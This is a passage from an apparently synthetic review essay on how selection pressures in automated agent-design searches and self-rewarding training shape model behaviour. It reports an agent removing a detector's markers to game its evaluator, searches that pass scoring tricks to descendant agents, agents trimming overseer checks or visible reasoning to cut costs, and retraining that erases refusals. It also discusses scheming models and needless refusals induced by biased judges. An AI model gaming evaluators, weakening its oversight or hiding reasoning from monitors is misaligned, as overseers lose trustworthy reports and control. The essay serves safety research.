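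An outside control would avoid this problem because it doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving future systems a part that the agent can't modify and can halt the rest. Their time limit is already a simple version of this, since it ends a run whatever the agent is doing.

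## What penalties on tokens and time select for

Besides setting a time limit on each run, a search can lower an agent's score for the tokens and time it uses. Developers usually do this to save money. But the penalty applies whether the agent is making a pointless retry, checking its work or asking the user a question, so it could change other behaviour too.

### How cost enters a search

The simplest method subtracts a price from the score:

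$$v(a) = s(a) - \lambda\, C(a)$$

Here $s(a)$ is the score of agent $a$, $C(a)$ is the tokens or time it uses, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is how much score the designers will give up to reduce $C(a)$ by one unit.

Robeyns and colleagues used a weighted version for their Self-Improving Coding Agent. If the agent scores $p$ on a task (between 0 and 1), costs $c$ dollars and takes $t$ seconds, its utility is

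$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{c}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{t}{300}\right)\right)$$

If the agent runs into the 300-second limit, the program halves its utility for that task.

Under these weights, an extra dollar lowers utility as much as losing 5 points of benchmark score, and an extra minute as much as losing 10. An agent that quits at once gets 0.5 for the money and time it saved, as much as an agent that solves the task but uses all the money and time allowed. The first agent spent an average of $1.91 and 130 seconds per task. At that rate, attempting tasks scores higher than quitting only if more than 31% of attempts succeed. The first agent solved 17% of its SWE-bench tasks, so an edit that made it skip them would probably have raised its utility. The search did not move toward skipping tasks, and later agents solved enough of them that trying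 scored higher than quitting. But the formula did not rule out skipping, and it gives a quick wrong answer the same utility as a quick admission of failure.

Utility rose from about 0.59 to 0.68 over the 15 rounds, and about four-fifths of the rise came from solving more tasks, assuming that the four benchmarks count equally and no task timed out. The average cost per task ranged from $1.58 to $2.70 with little trend. The last agent cost less than the first ($1.70 against $1.91) although it used more tokens, perhaps because a larger share of them were cached, and the provider charges less for text it has already processed. Robeyns and colleagues did not run a version without the cost and time terms, so the effect of those terms is unknown.

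A hard limit on tokens or time doesn't reward an agent for using less than the limit. Under the DGM's time limit, an agent that finishes just in time scores the same as one that finishes in a minute.

A search can also take resource use into account without setting a fixed penalty. *Discovering Effective Agent Memory Designs through Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search over the software that gives an agent its memory. One design beats another if it is at least as accurate, uses no more resources, and is better on at least one of the two. The designs that no other design beats form the Pareto frontier. The search shows this frontier to the model that proposes the next edits, and a person can choose a trade-off at the end.

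The frontier can keep designs that would not rank first under any fixed penalty on cost. Suppose three designs score 50%, 58% and 70% and cost 1, 2 and 3 cents per question. If a search subtracts a fixed number of points for each cent, the 58% design beats the cheapest only when that number is below 8, and beats the most accurate only when it is above 12. It can therefore never rank first, although it is on the frontier and might be a good parent. The frontier also keeps designs that are very cheap but almost useless.

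### The price of another attempt

In the retry example, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3. If the agent always makes $n$ attempts and receives a penalty of $c$ for each, its net score is $1-0.7^n-cn$.

| Attempts | No price | Price of 0.1 | Price of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.510 | 0.310 | 0.110 |
| 3 | 0.657 | 0.357 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 0.760 | 0.360 | −0.040 |
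| 5 | 0.832 | 0.332 | −0.168 |

Four attempts are best at a penalty of 0.1 and two are best at 0.2, but the margins are small. At 0.1, four attempts beat three by 0.003, which no benchmark of ordinary size could detect, so a real search would probably switch between three and four.

These optimum numbers hold only if the agent pays for every attempt. An agent that stops at its first success makes $(1-0.7^n)/0.3$ attempts on average, so its net score is

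$$(1-0.7^n)\left(1-\frac{c}{0.3}\right)$$

which keeps rising with $n$ at any price below 0.3. The agent makes another attempt only after a failure, and that attempt still has a 0.3 chance of success, so it is worth its price. The price does reward the agent for recognising success. With a limit of four attempts and a price of 0.1, the agent that stops scores 0.507, while the one that always makes four scores 0.360. Without a price they both score 0.760. It would therefore favour the stopping rule of the DGM's best Polyglot agent over the fixed three attempts of its best SWE-bench agent.

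A penalty does limit persistence if each failure lowers the chance that the next attempt succeeds. Suppose the agent solves half of the tasks with probability 0.6 per attempt and can never solve the other half. The first attempt succeeds 30% of the time, but the chance falls to 17% after one failure and 8% after two. The agent should give up after two failures if the penalty is 0.1 per attempt, and after one if it is 0.2. This version is closer to how real models fail, so a penalty can teach an agent to stop on hopeless tasks even if the benchmark gives no credit for stopping.

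### Searches with and without a price

The clearest published comparison comes from Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet*. Their system, MaAS, does not look for one best design. A small neural network, the controller, assembles a design for each question out of ready-made operators, such as step-by-step reasoning or a debate between copies of the model. It fills up to four layers, and one special operator ends the process early. This "supernet" is the whole distribution of designs that the controller might draw, and the search adjusts it to achieve

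$$\max_{P(G\mid q)}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(G;q,a) - \lambda\, C(G;q)\,\big]$$

where $q$ is a question, $a$ its correct answer, $G$ a design, $U$ its performance and $C$ its token cost. For each question, MaAS draws four designs, runs them, and gives each a weight that determines how likely the controller is to draw it again:

$$m_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_i p_i} - \lambda\,\frac{C_k}{\sum_i C_i}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that design $k$ gives the correct answer.

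Zhang, Niu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.001, 0.005 or 0.01. At 0.01, a design that used 70% of the four designs' tokens loses only 0.007, while the first term gives each of four equally good designs 0.25. The penalty therefore mostly breaks ties between designs that answer about equally well.

| Version | HumanEval (programming) | Cost per 1,000 questions | MATH (competition mathematics) | Cost per 1,000 questions |
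|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MaAS | 92.85% | $1.01 | 51.82% | $0.86 |
| Without the price | 92.94% | $1.38 | 51.19% | $1.28 |
| Without early exit | 91.44% | $1.67 | 51.53% | $1.04 |

Removing the penalty raised the cost by 37% on HumanEval and 49% on MATH but hardly changed accuracy, so much of the computation in the designs found without it was wasted. Larger penalties produced cheaper designs that were somewhat less accurate.

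The cost penalty explains only part of MaAS's advantage over other systems. MaAS cost $0.42 to run on the MATH test, compared with $1.66 for AFlow's single workflow, and their accuracy was nearly equal. If the ratio in the table applies, MaAS would have cost about $0.63 without the penalty, so most of the saving came from giving each question its own design. On two easy questions, the controller stopped at the second layer with probabilities of 0.37 and 0.47, and it sampled more layers on harder ones.

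Searches that don't penalize tokens or time often drift towards designs that cost more to run. In experiments by El and colleagues, the meta-agent that saw the whole archive wrote agents that cost more, on average, than those written by versions that saw only part of it. *HarnessX* (2026), however, reports that evolved scaffolds used about 25% fewer tokens per task on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, because better tool choices shortened the work. On ALFWorld they used about 60% more, because new prompts broke each chore into smaller steps.

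In *MOAE* (2026), another search with several objectives selected an agent that cost about as much to run as the one it started from. Shah and Kathrotia report in their survey that searches scoring agents on both solve rate and token use reduced tokens per task while matching or improving the solve rate.

These comparisons measured only accuracy and resource use, so they cannot show whether a search that penalises tokens or time produces agents that game the evaluator less, refuse more or ask fewer questions. *Discovering Effective Agent Memory Designs through Program Evolution* runs the same search in two modes, one for accuracy alone and one for accuracy and resource use. That set-up would suit such a test, but the paper records only the same two measures. *RobustSGPO* (2026) does measure other behaviour, including protected operations and handoffs between agents, but it gives competing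 search methods the same token budget and so does not test a penalty on the agents' own resource use.

### Speed priors and simplicity priors

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) first argued that a penalty on computation could affect whether training produces a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that itself searches for actions that serve some aim. That aim may differ from the one the developers had in training.

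The paper uses a simple model to explain when training would favour such a system. Suppose there are $N$ situations, each of which needs its own policy. Training has a total effort $P$ to spend, and it costs $f(x)$ to produce a system that can do an amount $x$ of searching in each situation. Training then favours the $x$ that maximises

$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N} + x$$

The first term is the effort left for preparing answers in advance, divided by the number of situations. If $f(x)=10x$, searching at run time is worthwhile once there are more than ten situations.

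A penalty on running time favours prepared answers, because looking one up is faster than searching. A penalty on length favours search, because a general method for solving mazes takes less space than a list of every turn in a long maze. "Risks from Learned Optimization" hypothesises that penalising length favours mesa-optimizers and penalising time disfavours them. Later writers call a preference for fast systems a speed prior and a preference for short ones a simplicity prior.

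Evan Hubinger argued the same year, in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, that a speed prior is not enough. If the tasks are so varied that the fastest way to solve them all is to train a new model on each, then the fastest program contains a training process. The penalty on the program does not ensure that this process produces fast or safe models. A commenter objected that a fast program would store good heuristics instead of learning them again each time. Hubinger concluded that a time penalty might still be part of a solution. *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment* summarises a further objection from his later work, that forcing models to use less computation would make them uncompetitive.

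Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* estimates the effects of speed and simplicity on whether training favors a model that behaves well only to gain power later. Such a model must work out that it should behave well, which he assumed takes at least ten of at most 10,000 sequential steps, or about 0.1% of the computation. Its simpler aim might save 0.0001% of its parameters. On these figures, the share of computation added is a thousand times the share of parameters saved, which counts against such models. He called the calculation hazy and noted that both effects could be too small to influence training.

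### Why the argument transfers badly to scaffolds

A scaffold search keeps the model frozen, and a token penalty depends on the number of tokens, not on what the network computes to produce each one. The penalty would be the same whether the network reasoned internally about a hidden aim or about the task, so it could not remove reasoning about the hidden aim. It can only affect reasoning that the model writes out, or the number of times the scaffold calls the model.

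Another problem is that small savings barely affect an agent's overall score. In Robeyns and colleagues' formula, a 0.1% saving on a two-dollar task counts as much as about a hundredth of a point of benchmark score. The noise in one of the DGM's scores is more than 200 times larger.

A token penalty also leaves out the length of the scaffold's code. Long prompts use tokens each time the model reads them, but code the model never sees uses none, so computation can move from the model into ordinary code. This is sensible in the Self-Improving Coding Agent, whose tool for finding definitions is faster and more reliable than a model reading files. It is less welcome in the ALFWorld program that relied on built-in lists. That program never called the model, so any token penalty would have ranked it above a legitimate agent with the same score.

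That part of the 2019 argument carries over, because the penalty favours prepared answers over working things out at run time. It is less clear whether this makes an agent safer. Ordinary code can also search, for instance by trying thousands of candidate solutions in a loop, and a penalty on tokens alone does not count that search. The memory-design search does not count local computation and MaAS counts only tokens, but Robeyns and colleagues' time term does include local computation.

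Memory weakens the penalty further. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* notes that a system able to save its results has more time to compute, which favours mesa-optimizers. An agent with notes can reason at length on one task, save its conclusion and reuse it on the next hundred using few tokens. Carlsmith qualifies his own estimate similarly, since a model with memory would not have to decide on its strategy again each time.

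Some designers limit the size of the scaffold, which is closer to a simplicity prior than a penalty on tokens or time is. *MetaAgent* (Zhang, Liu and Xiao, 2025) prompts a model to design a team with as few agents as the job needs, then has a model merge steps whose agents have similar roles. Performance fell without the merging. But a reviewer often has much the same role description as the agent whose work it reviews, so merging could also remove an independent check.

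### Checking, asking and readable reasoning

A search that penalizes tokens and time should still keep checks that save more than they use. Shah and Kathrotia report that automatic checks which catch errors early can stop an agent from wasting dozens of turns, and that cheap low-effort settings then match expensive ones. But a check that prevents harm outside the benchmark only adds to the penalty.

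Asking for confirmation is one example. Under Robeyns and colleagues' weights, an agent that waits a minute for the user's reply loses the equivalent of 10 points on that task, probably far more than it would lose for asking in a search without penalties on tokens and time.

The same formula may penalise a safety measure that the researchers built. An overseer checks on their agent about ten times in a full-length task, and the agent can edit the overseer. If the recorded cost includes these checks, making them less frequent would raise the agent's utility, unless the checks save more than they cost by cancelling stuck work. Robeyns and colleagues suggest adding safety tests to the benchmark, which would let the overseer's safety work count towards the score.

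Carlsmith lists time pressure, limited computation and plans that people can read as ways to make scheming harder. A penalty on tokens adds some of this pressure. But readable reasoning uses tokens, so the penalty also favours agents that write down less of their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read.

A token penalty might sometimes preserve behaviour that the benchmark doesn't measure. In Shao and colleagues' AFlow experiment, most refusals disappeared after the search replaced a single model call with several answers and a step to choose among them. A high enough penalty would have kept the single call, and probably more of the refusals. Researchers could test this by running the AFlow search at several penalty levels and giving each winner the same requests for malware. They would need to record the number of model calls in each winner, because a workflow could also use fewer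 tokens by shortening its prompts, which can remove safety instructions.

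## What archives and novelty rules keep alive

A search over agent designs needs a rule for what to do with agents that score low. The Self-Improving Coding Agent always builds on its best version so far, so a lower-scoring version gets no further descendants. The DGM keeps every working agent in its archive and sometimes edits a weak one, and it made almost no progress when its developers removed the archive. The reasons for keeping weak designs come from earlier work on evolving robots and other simulated designs.

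### Stepping stones and novelty search

A stepping stone is a weak design that leads, after further changes, to a strong one. Suppose a search scores maze-running robots by how close they finish to the exit, and the direct route leads to a dead end next to the exit. Robots that drive into the dead end score better than robots that turn back to look for another way, so a search that keeps only the best scorers will stay in the dead end.

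Novelty search, which the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed in the late 2000s, ignores the score. In a maze, it records where each robot finishes and favours robots that finish far from where earlier ones did. Finishing in a dead end soon stops being new, so the search moves on, and eventually some robot reaches the exit although nothing rewarded it for getting closer. The method's weakness is that many new behaviours are useless, and it favours those too.

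Quality-diversity methods combine the two aims by looking for many different designs that are each good of their kind. The best-known method is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). (Clune later worked on both Meta Agent Search and the DGM.) The user picks a few features to vary, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides their values into a grid. Each cell stores the best design found so far with those features. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (2018) calls this design the elite. *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017) describes the search loop. The program picks a stored design at random, changes it at random, measures the new design's features and score, and stores it if its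 cell is empty or holds a worse design. A light robot that walks badly therefore keeps its place until a better light robot appears, however well the heavy ones walk.

This needs many evaluations, though Mouret's paper aims to reduce the number. Zhang and colleagues estimate that running one coding agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so filling a ten-by-ten grid once would cost about $35,000. Somebody also has to decide which features of an agent matter and how to measure them. Most agent searches use a cheaper method.

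### How the DGM chooses parents

The DGM gives each agent in the archive a weight, and its chance of becoming the next parent is its share of the total weight:

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(s-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+c}$$

Here $s$ is the agent's score as a fraction and $c$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises steeply around a score of 50%. An agent that scores 50% and has no children has a weight of 0.50. With nine children, its weight would be 0.05, about the same as for an agent that scores 20% and has no children (0.047).

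Zhang and colleagues call the second factor a novelty bonus, but it measures how little the search has explored an agent and doesn't compare agents' behavior. A child that differs from its parent only by a renamed variable behaves identically and still enters the archive with the full bonus.

The discount applies to each agent separately, not to its family as a whole. Suppose the nine children in the example also score 50% and have no children of their own. Their combined weight is 4.5, so the search would draw the 20% agent only about once in 97 tries. Most of the draws soon go to a successful family, and Zhang and colleagues report that one agent in the SWE-bench run, number 24, led to a large number of later designs.

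The old agent can still be chosen for editing, unlike in a search that always edits the best agent. If the weights stayed as they are in the example, the old agent would have a 56% chance of getting at least one new child in 80 rounds. Returning to it can help because the search can try the same feature again. Zhang and colleagues found that different attempts at one feature, such as a finer editing tool, can perform very differently.

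The DGM's ablations don't show how much the bonus itself contributes. The developers compared the full system with one that had no archive and one that always edited the best agent, but not with one that chose parents by score alone but still gave weaker agents a chance. The archive might help mainly by letting the search abandon a bad edit, as in He's simulation of undirected edits.

### Measuring whether designs differ

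One way to measure novelty is with a language model, as in Meta Agent Search, where the meta-agent reviews each proposal for novelty. The DGM has no such filter, and Zhang and colleagues leave adding one to future work.

Two searches over things other than agent designs suggest what such a filter can do. *QD-Rec* (2026) describes a search over recommendations that uses a language model to compare each candidate with the most similar entries in the archive and check whether it is new. After about 100 evaluations the archive kept growing, but the average distance between its entries barely changed. Each new entry probably differed from its neighbours but fell within the range the archive already covered. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reports that rejecting near-duplicates helped a great deal in a search over programs. Most of the benefit came from comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that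 represent texts so that similar texts have similar numbers. Adding a language model as a second novelty check helped only marginally.

*Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) compares coding agents by which of a fixed set of test tasks they solve, recorded for each agent as a list of ones and zeros. The distance between two agents is one minus the cosine similarity of their lists. If two agents each solve 30 of 60 tasks, 24 of them the same, their similarity is 24/30, or 0.8, and their distance is 0.2. An agent's novelty is its average distance from the agents most similar to it. The search ranks possible parents by a combination of their score and the square root of their novelty, so that the score counts for more. An agent that differs from another only by a renamed variable would get no credit for the change, apart from chance differences between runs.

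### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) takes its name from the biologist Julian Huxley, who used the word "clade" for an ancestor and all its descendants. It rates an agent $a$ by pooling the test results of its clade:

$$\hat V(a) = \frac{\text{tasks passed by } a \text{ and its descendants}}{\text{tasks attempted by } a \text{ and its descendants}}$$

To choose a parent, the program draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred close to $\hat V(a)$ and edits the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wide for a clade with few results and narrow for one with many, so agents from little-tested clades are sometimes chosen. This method, Thompson sampling, explores without a separate bonus for novelty. The search makes the draws less random as its budget runs out.

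The DGM immediately tests every child that passes the first ten tasks on another 50, even if an older agent looks more promising. HGM instead decides after each task whether to test an existing agent again or create a new one. It creates one whenever $N^{0.6}$ is at least the number of agents, where $N$ is the number of tests so far. After 800 tests, it has about 55 agents, while the DGM could fully test only 13.

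*Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports how well each method's rating of an agent predicted the best result among that agent's descendants. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and the DGM rate an agent by its own score. All three searches started from the same agent and had a budget of 800 tests. They used GPT-5 models on SWE-bench and Qwen models on Polyglot.

| Method | Correlation with descendants' best result, SWE-bench | The same, Polyglot | Final score, SWE-bench (60 tasks) | Final score, Polyglot |
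|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.27 | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| DGM | 0.29 | 0.38 | 53.3% | 27.1% |
| HGM | 0.78 | 0.63 | 56.7% | 30.5% |

These correlations give more weight to ratings based on more tests. If every rating counts equally, HGM's lead on SWE-bench shrinks, with correlations of 0.51 for HGM, 0.44 for SICA and 0.41 for the DGM. The final scores of HGM and the DGM differ by about two tasks on each benchmark, which could easily be luck, and SICA's SWE-bench search broke down after 360 tests. HGM has a clearer advantage in computing time, using 517 processor hours on SWE-bench compared with the DGM's 1,231, though part of that difference comes from running more work in parallel.

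A longer HGM search on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the final agent scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent. A leading human-designed agent with the same model scored 39.6%, solving one task fewer than HGM's final agent.

Darzi and colleagues later compared HGM's way of choosing parents with a simpler rule that favoured edits to high-scoring parents. Over twelve runs in each of four settings, HGM's final agents scored 0.9 to 3.6 points higher on held-out tasks. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rating, because the simpler rule used most of its tests on 96 preliminary edits and then tried only 24 more, while HGM tried 144 or 176.

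The developers also prove that a search using the true value of each clade, instead of an estimate, could reproduce the decisions of a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that proofs require no resources, that tests are repeatable, and that only the final agent's score matters. Because the last assumption leaves out what agents do during the search, the theorem does not show whether the search is safe to run.

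### The Mendel Gödel Machine

The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) chooses parents the same way as HGM, but also uses logs from the archive to guide its edits. Some edits start from two logs of the same agent on different tasks, because a weakness that appears in both is more likely to lie in the scaffold. Others start from the logs of two agents from different families on the same task. If only one solved it, the agent that failed reads the successful log, works out what the other did differently and adapts its own code. A weak agent that solved a task a strong agent could not can therefore help the search without becoming a parent.

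MGM relies on agents having tried the same tasks, so it tests them more often on tasks that some earlier agent failed. Liu and colleagues ran an ablation on 60 Polyglot tasks, with 200 tests per search.

| Version | Score on the search tasks |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 50.8% |
| HGM | 77.9% |
| MGM without comparisons between agents | 74.6% |
| MGM without comparisons between tasks | 79.7% |
| Full MGM | 93.2% |

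Each kind of comparison alone did about as well as HGM, but using both added more than 15 points. The two kinds may complement each other, or the full MGM may have had a lucky run, since the table shows only one search per version. Liu and colleagues note that early in a search, when few agents have tried the same tasks, MGM may do no better than a search without comparisons.

### Whether earlier designs help the next one

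In experiments by El and colleagues, the meta-agent did worse when it saw every earlier design than when it saw only the seven starting designs or the seven best so far, even though stepping stones ought to help a meta-agent that can read the whole archive.

On the search set, the top 15 agents scored highest when the meta-agent saw the seven best designs. They averaged 53.1%, compared with 51.2% when it saw only the starting designs and 44.0% when it saw everything. But the agents also became more alike, as measured by the cosine similarity of their results on each question. If agents succeeded on different questions, a developer could send each question to the agent most likely to answer it correctly, but the agents from El and colleagues' searches mostly succeeded on the same ones. Coverage, the share of questions that at least one agent got right, was highest when the meta-agent saw only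 the starting designs.

Agents from the version that was shown everything were the least alike, partly because many of them performed poorly. An agent that fails almost every question has few successes in common with any other. El and colleagues note this bias and report similar trends when they instead count the questions on which two agents' results differ.

They also worked out when a search pays for itself. If designing an agent costs $C_0$, running it costs $C$ per question, and it answers a share $a$ correctly, then the cost per correct answer over $n$ questions is

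$$\frac{C_0 + nC}{na}$$

The design cost matters less as $n$ grows, so the search eventually pays off if $C/a$ is lower than for the best starting design. The version that saw only the starting designs paid off after about 15,000 questions on reading comprehension (DROP) and general knowledge (MMLU). It never paid off on the mathematics or science questions, and the other two versions never paid off on any of the questions.

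The mathematics result is surprising because the search raised held-out accuracy from 38.4% to 51.8%, a gain of more than a third. The agent's running cost must have risen by an even larger proportion for it never to pay off. The calculation doesn't include any value for accuracy in itself, so someone for whom wrong answers are expensive might still prefer the designed agent.

These findings don't contradict the DGM's results. El and colleagues' meta-agent writes a complete short program each time, so it can produce a good design without building on an earlier one. A DGM child inherits a whole codebase and changes one part of it, so its quality depends heavily on which parent the search chose. Stepping stones should therefore matter more in the DGM's kind of search, but no one seems to have compared the two on the same tasks.

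### Safe and unsafe designs in the same archive

An archive can preserve a safety feature that a single line of agents would lose. In the earlier example, where the agent asks the user to confirm before it deletes files, a single line of 30 edits kept the confirmation step 55% of the time. If an archive holds ten independent lines of that length, the chance that all ten have lost the step is about 1 in 2,700. Real lines share ancestors, so one early loss can remove the step from many of them, but the DGM never deletes the starting agent, which still has the step.

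However, the developers report an agent from only one of those lines, and its chance of having the step is still 55%. The other agents help only if somebody notices that the step is missing and goes back for it. On its own, the DGM would seldom return to a weak early agent, and any child of that agent would lack the winning line's later improvements.

MAP-Elites could protect the confirmation step better. If one feature of the grid recorded whether an agent asks before deleting files, the agents that ask would compete only with each other, and the search would keep improving the best of them. The developers would have to test every agent for the behaviour, which costs money, but they would not have to decide how many points it is worth. A novelty measure based only on which tasks an agent solved can't do this, because two agents that differ only in the confirmation step get the same results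 on a benchmark that never calls for it and so count as duplicates.

The same archive also keeps designs that game the evaluator. The DGM agent that removed the detector's markers was admitted because the admission rule requires only that a child can edit code. Gaming also makes an agent more likely to be chosen as a parent, since a trick that lifts its score from 40% to 50% nearly doubles its weight, from 0.27 to 0.50. The DGM bars agents with perfect scores from becoming parents, on the ground that they have nothing left to improve. That may have kept the marker-removing agent from having children, but an agent whose trick earned slightly less than a perfect score could still become a parent.

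Some novelty rules could favour tricks even more. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) describes an archive of models that gives a high novelty score to a model that solves tasks that better-scoring models fail. A task counts for more if a larger share of the models fail it. If a faulty test rejects every honest solution to a task, nearly all honest models fail that task, so it gets close to the highest possible weight. A model that exploits the faulty test is the most likely to get that credit.

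HGM's rating has a similar weakness. It favours agents whose descendants score well, and a trick built into the scaffold passes to every descendant until a later edit removes it. He estimated that, in the DGM's main run, parents that scored 10 points higher had children that scored about 6.5 points higher. Genuine improvements are inherited too, so the rating doesn't distinguish them from tricks.

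MGM adds another route, because an agent can copy a method from the log of an agent in a different family. If that agent passed the task by reading a leaked answer, the other agent learns from that example. This would also make the archive harder to clean. In the DGM every agent has one parent, so developers who find a bad edit can remove the agent that introduced it and all its descendants. In MGM a copied trick may survive in families that share no ancestor with the source after the search first branched. Developers could find these copies only if the search recorded which logs each edit drew on.

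There is little evidence on which effect is stronger. Liu and colleagues warn that a faulty or adversarial edit can persist in later descendants, and Darzi and colleagues note that a search can keep a lineage that the evaluator later rejects, but neither group measured how often these things happen. Wang, Zhang and Shao's audit found that early flagged edits often survive, but it did not compare searches with and without an archive. To make that comparison, researchers could build two starting agents that are identical except that one has a confirmation step and the other has a known scoring trick. They could then run the search from both under each parent rule, and record how many agents in the final archive have each feature and how often the reported winner does.

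## Models that judge and retrain themselves

All the searches described so far leave the model's weights frozen. In weight-level self-modification, a model changes its own weights by generating its own training data or by writing new values directly. These changes are harder to check and undo.

A scaffold edit is code, so a developer can read it. A round of training changes a huge number of weights by tiny amounts, and reading the new values doesn't reveal how the model's behavior will change. Training can also damage abilities it wasn't meant to affect, including the ability to refuse requests, because the same weights support all of them. Retraining can therefore erase refusals, while a scaffold search can only work around them.

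Most of these systems also have a single lineage, like the DGM without its archive. Each round trains the newest model, and the system can't choose an older one. Developers can save earlier weights, but going back to them loses every gain made since.

Selection here acts on the model's outputs instead of on whole agents. The model produces several answers, or several sets of training data, and an evaluator scores them. Training then makes the model more likely to produce outputs like the highest-scoring ones. The result depends largely on the evaluator, which in some systems is the model itself.

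### Self-rewarding language models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a model answer questions, grade its own answers and train on the grades. Developers usually train a separate grader on human preferences and then freeze it, so the grader can't improve along with the model it trains. Yuan and colleagues wanted to remove that limit.

"Self-Rewarding Language Models" started with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. In each round of self-training, a separate, fixed model wrote new questions and the current model wrote four answers to each. The current model then graded each answer out of 5 three times, and the program averaged the grades. The best and worst answers to a question formed a pair, unless their grades were equal. The model trained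 on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942.

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings when grading | Average answer length | Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 | 60.3% |
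| After one round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 | 59.3% |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 | 57.7% |

The model became a better grader although the loop added no new examples of grading. But most of the improvement came before the loop began, when training on the 1,630 grading examples raised its agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%. The wording of the grading prompt mattered even more. With a different prompt, the model's agreement with people before that training was 26.6% instead of 65.1%.

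The win rate is harder to interpret because GPT-4 judged the comparisons and the answers more than doubled in length. Judges tend to rate longer answers higher, and Yuan and colleagues say length may explain part of the gain. Their grading prompt may have encouraged longer answers, since it gives one of the five points to answers that address the question "directly and comprehensively". The researchers also compared answers to 50 questions without knowing which model wrote each one, and they too preferred the later models. Mathematics and logical reasoning improved little or not at all, which they take as a sign that the method mainly helps a model use what it already knows.

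The researchers also used comparisons by an outside model, Claude 2, to decide when to stop training. Every 200 training steps, Claude 2 compared the trained model's new answers with its previous ones. They ran only these two rounds of self-training, with one model, and left tests of safety and evaluator gaming to later work.

### When the judge shares the candidate's errors

Suppose a model usually gets a treaty's date wrong, and of its four answers only one is right. If the model makes the same error when it grades them, it ranks a wrong answer above the right one, and training on that ranking makes the only correct answer less likely. A different grader that had learned the correct date would do less harm here, even if it made just as many mistakes overall.

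*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses an extreme version of this loop, in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model itself gives it:

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the answer and $\pi_t$ is the model after $t$ rounds. If the model gives the wrong date with probability 0.6 and the right one with probability 0.3, the wrong answer gets a reward about 0.69 higher, and training widens the gap. On a question where the model is already more likely to give the right answer, the same rule makes it right more often. This explains how accuracy can rise without outside information, but it also suggests a limit, because the loop cannot correct an answer that the model usually gets wrong. In reasoning tasks, such rewards have sometimes worked better than trained graders.

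A judge's preference for its own writing is a different problem. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) cites Panickssery and colleagues' finding that models can recognise their own text, and that the better they recognise it, the more they favour it. In Yuan and colleagues' loop, the same model wrote all four answers, so this preference should raise all four grades by similar amounts and mostly cancel out, whereas shared errors raise the grades of the wrong answers in particular.

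*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studies models trained to score well with a judge that was a copy of themselves. After one round of training, the number of wrong answers had barely changed, but a frozen copy of the original judge accepted far more of them. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 89% for a model with 4 billion weights, from 44% to 93% for one with 8 billion, and from 60% to 89% for one with 14 billion. These rates come from an audit sample of 128, but the increases are large and consistent.

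When the reward came from the judge, the judge's scores rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. A control run used the same training method and data but rewarded exact matches with the right answer. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's verdicts hardly changed, so the source of the reward caused the difference.

Judges from two other model families also accepted more of the new errors after training, with the rate rising from 48% to 57% for Llama and from 76% to 92% for Gemma. A judge from the same family, 3.5 times the size of the model, still accepted 77%. These results weaken the case for using a different or larger model as the judge. The effect resembles that of the fixed preamble that raised the pass rate in Wahi's compliance tests, but a developer can't delete a persuasive style from the weights the way they can delete a preamble from a prompt.

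A judge's errors can also make a model too cautious. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes models that learned to decline questions they could answer correctly, because the judge that rewarded them underrated that kind of answer. Using several judges did not remove the problem when they shared this bias.

### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue in *Self-Adapting Language Models* that methods like Yuan and colleagues' are limited by how well the model can already judge. Their system, SEAL, lets a model choose what to train on but bases the reward on questions with known answers.

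In their main experiment, the model reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it. Zweiger and colleagues call this text a self-edit. A short round of training on the self-edit produces an updated copy of the model, which answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The self-edit earns a reward according to how well the updated copy does. In symbols,

$$\theta' = \mathrm{train}(\theta, E), \qquad \max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(C,\tau)}\,\mathbb{E}_{E \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid C)}\big[\,r(E,\tau,\theta)\,\big]$$

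where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $C$ is the passage, $\tau$ is the set of questions, $E$ is a self-edit that the model $\pi_\theta$ writes, and $r$ is the reward, which depends on how the updated weights $\theta'$ do on $\tau$.

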